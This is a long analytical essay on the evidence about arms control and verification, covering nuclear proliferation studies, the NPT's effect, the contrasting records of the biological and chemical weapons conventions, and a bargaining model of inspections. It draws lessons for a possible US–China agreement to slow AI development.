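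Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished three stages of seeking nuclear weapons: exploration, when a government seriously considers the option; pursuit, when it launches a programme; and acquisition, when it has a weapon. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea from the late 1930s onwards, 17 that launched programmes (16 in a reprint of the same summary) and ten that acquired deliverable weapons.

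To limit guesswork, Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year the state's highest decision maker authorised it. The rule is clear, but the authorisation is often secret or undocumented. Jo and Gartzke also treat having weapons as a separate stage from having a programme, because a state can have a programme without making weapons. India, for example, exploded a device in 1974 but held off making weapons until the late 1980s.

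Security threats are among the best-supported predictors of whether a state seeks nuclear weapons. Singh and Way used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state takes a step in a given year if it has not already done so. They found that states in long-running rivalries or frequent military disputes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) also found that security concerns helped to explain both which states started weapons programmes and which acquired weapons.

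States with a powerful ally seem less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Singh and Way found this for states under a great power's protection, and Bleek and Lorber (2014) reached a similar result in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue that a state wants the bomb if it faces a serious threat that no ally will reliably handle. To get it, the state must also be strong enough to deter an attack on its programme, or have an ally that protects it. Weak states without such an ally may badly want the bomb and still fail to get it, as Iraq and Syria did. The United States and China have no stronger ally that could reassure them or make them stop, so an AI slowdown agreement between them would lack one of the main restraints found in these studies.

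Industrial and technical capacity also matters, since a poor country can seldom build a bomb even if it wants one. Singh and Way found that economic development raised the risk of proliferation. Mattiacci and Jones found that states with the technical ability to produce a nuclear weapon were more likely both to pursue one and to acquire one.

Researchers disagree more about the effect of outside help. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, such as weapon designs or help in building plants that make bomb material. Suppliers choose whom to help, though, and Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) studies that choice separately. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) argues that even peaceful nuclear cooperation made weapons programmes more likely, especially in states that faced security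 threats. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) counters that a nuclear energy programme provides useful technology but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

Studies disagree on whether the treaty itself reduces proliferation. Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces their summary. Six studies found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This is weaker evidence than 13 separate experiments would provide, because the studies largely examine the same few weapons programmes. Jo and Gartzke found that members were less likely to start programmes, but that the treaty's existence had not reduced proliferation worldwide.

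### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

Most of these studies controlled for rivalry, wealth and other visible differences between members and non-members, but not for how much a state had wanted to join. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to control for that as well.

1. They estimate how likely each state was to ratify the NPT in each year, drawing on its general willingness to join treaties as well as its other characteristics.
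2. They match each country-year inside the treaty with a similar country-year outside it. A member that had been very likely to join is therefore compared with a non-member that had also been likely to join, and not with a state like India.
3. They discard observations without a good match.
4. They run a regression on the remaining sample to estimate how membership changes the chance that a state pursues weapons in a given year.

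A state with a high risk of proliferating has an estimated 6.65 percent chance of seeking nuclear weapons each year if it is outside the treaty and a 1.14 percent chance if it is a member, a reduction of 83 percent. An average state's risk would be much lower in both cases.

If the yearly chance stayed at 6.65 percent, a state outside the treaty would have about a 50 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at some point in ten years (1 − 0.9335^10). The same calculation for a member gives about 11 percent.

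This calculation is only illustrative. A state's risk varies over ten years as wars, alliances and leaders change. Programmes also run for years, so one year's outcome depends partly on the last. Hidden differences between states also matter. Suppose that half of the non-members had a yearly chance of 13.3 percent and the other half had none. The average in the first year would still be 6.65 percent, but only about 38 percent of all non-members would pursue weapons within ten years.

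The larger problem is that matching cannot adjust for motives that weren't measured. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* groups the explanations for joining under national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that come with the treaty, and domestic politics. Some of these are hard to measure, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that. CSIS makes this objection but still calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, partly because, by their calculation, an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

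Suppose, for illustration, that determined governments have a 20 percent chance each year of starting a nuclear weapons programme, that other governments never start one, and that the treaty has no effect. To produce the two estimates, about 33 percent of the matched non-members but only 6 percent of the matched members would have to be determined. Such a gap is possible, since wanting a bomb is the best reason to stay out of the treaty. But it would have to remain after matching on everything that Fuhrmann and Lupu could measure. The treaty therefore probably restrains some states, though it may reduce the chance of a programme by less than 83 percent.

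The estimate also rests mainly on the treaty's first 25 years. France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all joined in the 1990s, leaving hardly any non-members to compare with members. And it combines the effects of the promise, the inspections and pressure from much stronger states. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their programmes because the United States pressured them. If such pressure accounts for much of the NPT's effect, little of that effect would carry over to an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI.

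### Few cases and uncertain dates

These datasets contain thousands of country-years but few nuclear weapons programmes, which limits what they can show about why states pursue the weapons. Montgomery and Sagan (2009) stressed this problem in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*. Bleek's highest count is 17 programmes, several of which began before the NPT existed. With so few, adding one doubtful case or moving a starting date can change which results are statistically significant.

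The members in the table show how easily this can happen. If South Korea's programme ended before April 1975, the country sought weapons outside the treaty and stopped once inside it, which favours the treaty. If the programme ended in 1976, South Korea also violated the treaty. Datasets differ by almost a decade on when Iraq's programme started. A researcher who extended the data to 2026 would have to decide how to classify Iran, which is in breach of its safeguards agreement and has uranium that the agency cannot find, although nobody has publicly shown that it has resumed building a weapon.

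Bell (2016) tested the proposed causes more generally in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*. He first reran the statistical models with many combinations of control variables and found that many of the relationships depended on which controls were included. He then used cross-validation, fitting models to part of the data and checking how well they predicted the rest. Most of the factors proposed in earlier studies explained or predicted proliferation poorly.

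These results weaken the case, made by Bleek (2010) in *Why Do States Proliferate?*, for using the models to forecast what a particular state will do. Threats and allies may still matter, because a factor can raise a risk substantially and still be a poor predictor when the event is rare. If a bitter rivalry tripled the yearly chance of starting a programme from 0.3 to 0.9 percent, more than 99 out of 100 states in such rivalries would still not start one in a given year, so a forecaster who ignored rivalry and always predicted restraint would almost always be right.

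## Does verification explain the different records of the biological and chemical weapons bans?

Studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have very few weapons programmes to work with. We can also study the effect of verification by comparing two treaties that differ in verification but are alike in most other respects. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapon for all their members, and nearly every state belongs to both. Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 members of the first, and the second has 193. The chemical convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, while the biological convention has no inspectors.

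| | Biological weapons ban | Chemical weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| States outside | Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia, Syria | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |
| What members report | Yearly information on laboratories and vaccine plants, as a political promise | Weapons, weapons plants, and industrial sites that handle certain chemicals |
| Routine inspections | None | Stockpiles, destruction plants and civilian industry |
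| What a suspicious member can do | Ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council | Ask for clarification or demand a challenge inspection |

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared before 2023, and inspectors watched the destruction of the largest ones. Inspections probably explain part of this difference, but the treaties also date from different periods, and biological weapons are much easier to hide than chemical weapons.

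### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the biological ban while it was expanding its own weapons work. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and drugs. By some estimates, Biopreparat and the military's laboratories together employed as many as 60,000 people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, said that a single plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months of wartime production. The plant and its huge fermenters existed, but nobody has been able to confirm that figure.

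Western governments had one strong clue, an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American intelligence suspected a nearby military laboratory. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site, so the dispute lasted more than a decade, and some prominent American scientists found the Soviet story plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then visited the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team relied mainly on interviews, hospital lists, gravestones and weather records, so independent investigators could probably have reached the same conclusion in 1979 if the Soviet government had let them in.

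The most important evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Under pressure from Britain and the United States, the Soviet government let a joint team from the two countries visit four sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but the visitors still saw chambers for testing explosive aerosols and production equipment that made little sense for vaccines. Alibek, one of the Soviet experts who visited American sites that December, later wrote that he had always assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he saw that their old weapons plants had been idle for years. Inspections in the 1970s might therefore have both exposed Soviet cheating and removed one of the reasons for it.

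The three governments agreed on further visits in September 1992, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s over access to military sites. Russia's military biological laboratories are still closed to outsiders.

### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq had signed but not ratified the biological ban when it built its weapons, though it often appears on lists of states that violated the treaty. It ratified in 1991, after the Security Council demanded it as part of the Gulf War settlement. By then it had filled about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to its own later declarations.

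UN inspectors took four years to prove that Iraq had run a biological weapons programme, even though the Security Council had given them much wider powers than any arms control treaty provides. Iraq told them that its main production plant, Al Hakam, made animal feed. The inspectors learned from Iraq's foreign suppliers that it had bought nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It admitted to filling weapons with them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the arms programmes, defected that August. The case shows that inspectors can uncover a biological programme, but these inspectors had trade records and years of access to a defeated country.

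South Africa was a full member of the treaty when it ran a much smaller programme, Project Coast, from the early 1980s. Most of the details emerged in the late 1990s through a criminal investigation and the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

### Current American accusations

The United States publishes yearly judgements on which states are complying with the biological weapons ban. These rest largely on secret intelligence and are the view of one government. In its April report, the State Department (2025) finds two members in violation. It says that Russia maintains an offensive programme and "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It also says that North Korea, a member since 1987, has a dedicated national programme.

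The State Department makes weaker claims about the other two countries, Iran and China. It believes that Iran has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research, but doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open. It is concerned about China's military research on toxins, and lacks the information to say whether China destroyed a programme that the department believes ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s.

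American judgements of Russian compliance have changed several times. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a State Department paper by the official then responsible for the subject, traces the wording. The 1984 and 2005 reports both said that Moscow had an offensive programme. In 2010 the department saw "no indications" that Russian research had a forbidden purpose. By 2020 it said only that it could not conclude that Russia had destroyed what it inherited, and by 2025 it was again asserting that an offensive programme existed. Russian conduct may have changed over these years, and the available evidence and relations between the two countries did change. Without inspections, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the shifts in American judgement.

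Accusations have also faded without any investigation. According to Arms Control Today, an American report from the George W. Bush years named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, including Cuba and Syria. Neither is among the four countries the State Department assessed in 2025. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running forbidden laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, ten members abstained, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. The charge had little evidence behind it, but even a well-founded complaint would have failed if the accused state had a veto, as the Soviet Union did in 1979.

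### Chemical stockpiles destroyed under inspection

A state that joins the chemical ban must declare its weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors then check the declaration against the actual stocks, seal them and watch their destruction. They also visit civilian factories, because many chemicals needed for weapons have ordinary uses.

Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, of which Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000. On 7 July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of these declared stocks.

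This was much later than the treaty's original deadline of April 2007, which members could extend only to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States more than eleven years after the final deadline. Both had underestimated the cost, and Americans who lived near the depots had fought plans to burn the weapons. The other members responded in 2011 by asking the late states for timetables and regular reports. The delay was a clear but open breach of the treaty, and it fits Chayes and Chayes's view that lack of capacity causes many violations. Inspectors helped keep the problem small because they could confirm that the remaining weapons were still in storage and shrinking in number.

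India and South Korea offer some evidence that the prospect of inspection encouraged honesty. India had publicly denied having chemical weapons but declared about 1,000 tonnes after joining the ban. South Korea also declared a stockpile, though it asked the OPCW not to name the country. Both then destroyed everything they had declared. Under a treaty without inspectors, they could have quietly destroyed the weapons or kept them, and nobody would have known which they had done.

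### What the chemical inspectors missed

Libya joined the chemical ban in 2004, declared a stockpile and began to destroy it under inspection. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government found artillery shells filled with mustard agent that he had never declared.

The same thing happened in Syria on a larger scale. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW verified their destruction by the following year. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which any state may keep for purifying water, though Syrian forces also used sarin in 2017. Chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin, so the change suggests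 that losing the declared stockpile limited what Assad could do.

OPCW inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was false. Their samples contained traces of agents that Syria had not mentioned, and Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times when they questioned it. But they could not find the missing weapons until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited them back. In May 2026 they confirmed the discovery of undeclared munitions and extensive documents. The cache included rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria has since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014.

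In both countries, the hidden weapons became known when the government that had hidden them fell. The Soviet and South African biological programmes also became public largely through defectors and political change. It is hard to judge how much today's inspectors are missing, because nobody gets to see what governments still in power have left out of their declarations.

Russia is the most important example. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. A British woman who came into contact with the poison died that July. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies it. Ford notes that the 1993 American compliance report had already mentioned published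 claims about such an agent, and that the 2003 and 2005 reports called Russia's declarations incomplete.

The convention's lists of chemicals, which guide routine inspections, did not include Novichoks until 2020. That year the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. Britain linked them to the Salisbury attack and to a different chemical believed to have killed Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

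Under the treaty, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that state's territory. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No member has ever demanded one. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples taken in Britain and did not demand entry to a Russian laboratory. An inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed Britain and seemed to clear Russia. The inspected state can also delay entry for more than four days after the inspectors arrive in the country, which is long enough to clean a small laboratory. The right to demand inspections may still deter some states from building large secret plants, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

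Inspection also costs money, which members can withhold. Koblentz reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, even though the new Syrian government is cooperating. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker 2026) describes limits on American funding for two international agencies that the State Department considers useful to national security.

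### Would the records have differed anyway?

The chemical weapons ban, which is the inspected treaty, does not have fewer accused violators than the biological weapons ban. In 2022 the United States judged that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to comply with the chemical ban (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). It criticised the same number of countries under the biological ban in 2025, in less firm language. Because inspections produce more evidence of violations, these counts are a poor way to compare the treaties, and the case for verification has to rest on what happened to the weapons themselves.

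Timing explains part of the difference. The first 17 years of the biological ban fell during the Cold War, while the chemical ban opened for signature a year after the Soviet Union dissolved. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have cheated on a chemical treaty with inspectors in 1975. By the time such a treaty existed, the two largest owners, the United States and Russia, had already decided to give up most of their chemical weapons. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut to 5,000 tonnes each. Together they held about 94 percent of the 72,304 tonnes that members of the convention later declared. If both had kept the 1990 promise without the convention, it would account for the destruction of at most about 14,600 tonnes, or a fifth of the total. The convention's share may be larger, because the 1990 agreement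 never took effect and Russia was short of money. Western governments paid for much of the Russian destruction, and they might have paid less without inspectors to confirm that it was happening.

Military usefulness matters too. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) notes a general view that chemical weapons have little military value, although they have killed thousands of people since 1993. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, so the weapons add little for a state with nuclear arms and a modern army. They were more useful to Assad, who was losing a civil war and used them on people without protection. Usefulness therefore helps to explain which members broke the chemical ban. It explains less well why the biological ban had a worse record. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because officials thought them unreliable, yet the Soviet Union expanded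 its biological weapons programme.

Biological weapons are easier to hide than chemical ones, which is probably the most serious alternative explanation to verification. A chemical arsenal fit for a major war weighs thousands of tonnes and needs special plants and guarded depots, while a biological programme can keep cultures in a freezer and grow them in a vaccine factory when needed. This made cheating on the biological ban easier. It also helps to explain why the treaty has no inspectors, since American and British officials doubted in the early 1970s that inspections could work, and the Soviet Union opposed them in any case. Ease of hiding could therefore have led to both the lack of inspectors and the cheating.

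How much a state has to hide seems to matter more than whether the weapon is chemical or biological. The Novichok poisonings required only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which is about as easy to hide as a biological culture, and chemical inspectors failed to detect it. The Soviet biological programme, by contrast, was enormous, and the visits of 1991 suggest that inspectors who knew where to look could have found evidence of it.

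Membership also affects the count of violators, though to a lesser extent. The United States believes that North Korea has both kinds of weapon. North Korea counts as a violator of the biological ban, which it joined, but not of the chemical ban, which it never joined. Inspections may have helped to keep it out. If so, verification improved the chemical ban's record by discouraging a likely cheat from joining, without reducing North Korea's chemical weapons.

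Comparing Russia's conduct under the two treaties removes some of these problems, because the government and the period are the same. Since the 1990s Russia has let inspectors watch it destroy about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Over the same period it has declared almost nothing about its biological programme and kept visitors out of the military laboratories that ran it. If the American findings are right, it has secretly kept both a chemical and a biological weapons capability. Verification seems to have helped eliminate a large chemical arsenal that Russia no longer much wanted, and to have assured other states that it was gone, but it did not make Russia disclose a small chemical programme that it wanted to keep.

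### Why the biological protocol failed in 2001

Members of the biological weapons ban spent more than six years trying to add verification. A conference in 1994, prompted partly by the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspicious sites on request.

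On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. The Bush administration had three main objections:

- The protocol would not catch cheats. Thousands of civilian sites could make biological agents, the draft covered only some of them, and a violator could clean its equipment before a visit.
- Inspectors might learn the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies.
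- Other states might use the protocol to attack controls on exports of sensitive biological equipment.

Supporters replied that the protocol would have made cheating riskier and more expensive and given states a procedure for settling suspicions like those about Sverdlovsk, though it was never meant to prove compliance beyond doubt. They also pointed to the chemical ban, which lets a host cover equipment and restrict access to protect legitimate secrets. American chemical companies had helped design those rules and supported ratification, whereas drug companies opposed random visits. Some supporters complained that the United States rejected the draft as weak after helping to weaken it during the negotiations.

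The New York Times revealed in September 2001 that the Pentagon had been testing the American claim that inspectors could easily miss a small facility. In a project called Bacchus, a team had bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small plant in the Nevada desert that could have made anthrax. It made a harmless substitute instead, and the project cost about $1.6 million. The project supported the claim, but it also showed that the United States had biodefence work it would have found awkward to declare, because such a plant looks much like a violation from the outside.

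The American argument was strong for small programmes but weaker for large ones like Biopreparat, which would have had to leave whole factories out of its declarations or explain them to visitors. Other governments could in theory have adopted the protocol without the United States, but they did not try. The negotiations stopped, and members did not put verification back on their agenda for 21 years.

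### Verification returns to the agenda

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a result. It was due to finish in December 2025 but did not, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an essay by a long-standing observer of these meetings, the main proposal on verification would create another group, open to all members, to develop concrete measures, possibly including legally binding ones. Even if the members adopted this proposal, they would only have agreed to negotiate about verification.

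Even this has met resistance. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the August 2026 session, records that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Iran and Russia had objected at earlier sessions. Delegates had by then agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5 percent of the draft report, but had left some of the hardest issues for last. Italy's ambassador, who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the process might collapse without an agreement. The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and has five days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates on the first day that the convention still has no way to verify compliance.

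The United States had seemed to change its position a year earlier. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw the announcement as a political opening. The Trench was sceptical, and later events support its doubts. The administration published no plan. At a side event in Geneva that December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states to fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He added that it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not explain how, and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech.

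AI could plausibly help to analyse what states already disclose by comparing their reports with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, much as UN inspectors compared Iraq's account with its suppliers' records. But the State Department counts just over 110 yearly reports from the 186 members in 2024, and says that Russia's have never revealed its military sites. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* adds that violators could adapt the same algorithms to evade monitoring. And even if an AI system identified a suspicious laboratory, the convention would give nobody the right to enter it.

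## Why do states refuse inspections that could prove their compliance?

The United States rejected inspections under the biological weapons ban in 2001 partly because inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Other governments have had the same fear. An inspector who checks that a base holds no forbidden missiles also sees how well guarded it is and what else the army keeps there, and an adversary could exploit that information. A state that is complying fully may therefore refuse an inspection, even though refusing makes it look guilty. This conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets is called the transparency–security tradeoff.

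*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if they agreed to arm less. Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation for why they don't, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked. They model when a state would be willing to do that.

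### The model

In the model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. They are in a dispute, and in each period they have something worth 1 unit to divide between them. Each period has four steps:

1. The monitor offers a division or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A costly action ends the bargaining.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to inspection, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
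3. If it accepts, it decides whether to spend money on secretly developing a weapon.
4. If the attempt succeeds, the state reveals the weapon and can demand a larger share from then on. If the attempt fails, the monitor may or may not detect it.

Coe and Vaynman assume that the weapon is worth its cost, so without a deal the state will try to build it. The monitor then either tolerates this or takes its costly action. Under a deal, the monitor offers the state a larger share for staying unarmed and withdraws the offer if it discovers cheating. A deal without inspections, in which the monitor relies on its own satellites and spies, is possible if:

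δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the present value of one unit received in the next period, and is less than 1.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- k is what one period of arming costs.
- W is what the state can expect to get once it has the weapon.
- V is what it can expect to get if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.
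- S is the surplus, meaning how much better off the two states are in total under the deal than if it collapses.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment, which is the loss of the reward, up to S, that the monitor can offer the state for complying. The state loses this reward if the weapon works, with probability λ, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it, with probability τ(1−λ).

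### A worked example

Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and S = 1. If the weapon would gain the state 3 units, the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.17. The left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so the deal can hold if τ, the monitor's chance of detecting a failed attempt, is at least 0.10.

| Gain from the weapon (W − V) | Temptation to cheat | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | None |
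| 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.98 | More than 1, so no deal |

Doubling the gain from 3 to 6 more than quadruples the detection chance the deal needs. The example holds S and V fixed, but in the full model both depend on what the two states would do without a deal. For instance, a more powerful weapon might lead the monitor to attack rather than tolerate the arming, which would change both values. The figures therefore illustrate how the required detection chance changes with the gain, and they don't estimate how much monitoring a real agreement needs.

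Two of Coe and Vaynman's examples follow the same logic. A treaty that allows a country a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less. A limit on warships needs less outside help to monitor than a limit on equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is huge and looks nothing like a cargo vessel.

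### When inspectors learn too much

If satellites and spies cannot provide the necessary detection chance, inspections can raise it. The first condition still applies, with the higher τ and with values of S and V that reflect what the monitor could do with its new knowledge. But a deal with inspections must also meet a second condition. The monitor must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If M is what the monitor would get from doing so after inspections, the condition is:

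1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

The right side is the value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future. The left side adds the one unit at stake in the current period, what the monitoring state could gain by exploiting its knowledge, and what the other state could gain by shutting out the inspectors and then arming. If the left side is larger, no division of the stakes can keep both states in the deal.

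In the example, the stakes are worth 10 units, and the two states would together get 9 of them without a deal. If the weapon is worth 3 units, M can exceed what the monitor would get without a deal by at most about 0.8 units. If it is worth 6 units, that margin falls to about 0.5. A more tempting weapon therefore requires more openness but reduces how much the deal can allow. If inspections reveal too many other secrets, no amount of openness satisfies both conditions, and the two states go on arming.

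The model also implies that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming. Suppose one side could quickly build a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower side would learn of any cheating immediately, so its military position would be no worse than if it had never made the deal. Until then, both sides would have saved the cost of an arms race.

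This seems to contradict the last row of the table, where even certain detection isn't enough. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman assume very short periods, in which an attempt to arm rarely succeeds. If the chance of success and the cost were each 0.01 instead of 0.1, even a gain of 20 would require a detection chance of only about 0.18. The implication therefore holds only if the monitor can check often compared with the time it takes to build the weapon. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

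In most rivalries, including the one between the United States and China, both sides can arm. Coe and Vaynman cover this case in an online appendix and reach similar results, except that there is no deal unless both sides find the inspections safe.

How severe this tradeoff is depends partly on the weapon. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the material into a bomb takes much less space, and a state could do it at almost any military base and pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Visits to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets. The tradeoff also tends to be worse for secretive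 governments, because more of what inspectors would see in an open society is already public.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

To end the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. That year Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared, along with records that could have proved this. It then spent seven years in disputes with the inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely to remove weapons that no longer existed.

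Coe and Vaynman attribute these disputes to the tradeoff. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, so Washington needed inspections. Convincing inspections had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the security organisation responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the security organisation also protected him. The United States was also trying to have him overthrown. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam's officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

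This account works less well for the first years, when Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had something to hide. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's earlier lies left it without a good option, because new admissions and continued denial both made the lifting of sanctions less likely. In a 2023 lecture with the same title, she traced the problem to a decision in the spring of 1991. Iraq's weapons scientists advised the government to admit everything, because it could not hide such large programmes. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the programmes, decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Within weeks, inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 trucks taking away equipment that was useful only for making nuclear weapons. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme, then admitted it a few days later.

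Braut-Hegghammer also found that Saddam had less control over his officials than outsiders assumed. When he finally ordered full cooperation, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to obey. Some employees hid documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them later, and some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them there were no weapons left. He had also never had a clear picture of how his nuclear scientists were performing, according to War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. A government with this little control may be unable to prove its compliance even if it is willing to accept the security risk.

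Another explanation is that Iraq had little to gain from inspections. Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025) draws on the captured recordings to argue that Saddam stopped cooperating because he concluded that nothing he did would end the sanctions. He had reason to think so, since in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said she did not agree that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Pauly also finds evidence that Iraq feared for the regime's security, but mostly from the later 1990s, especially after 1998.

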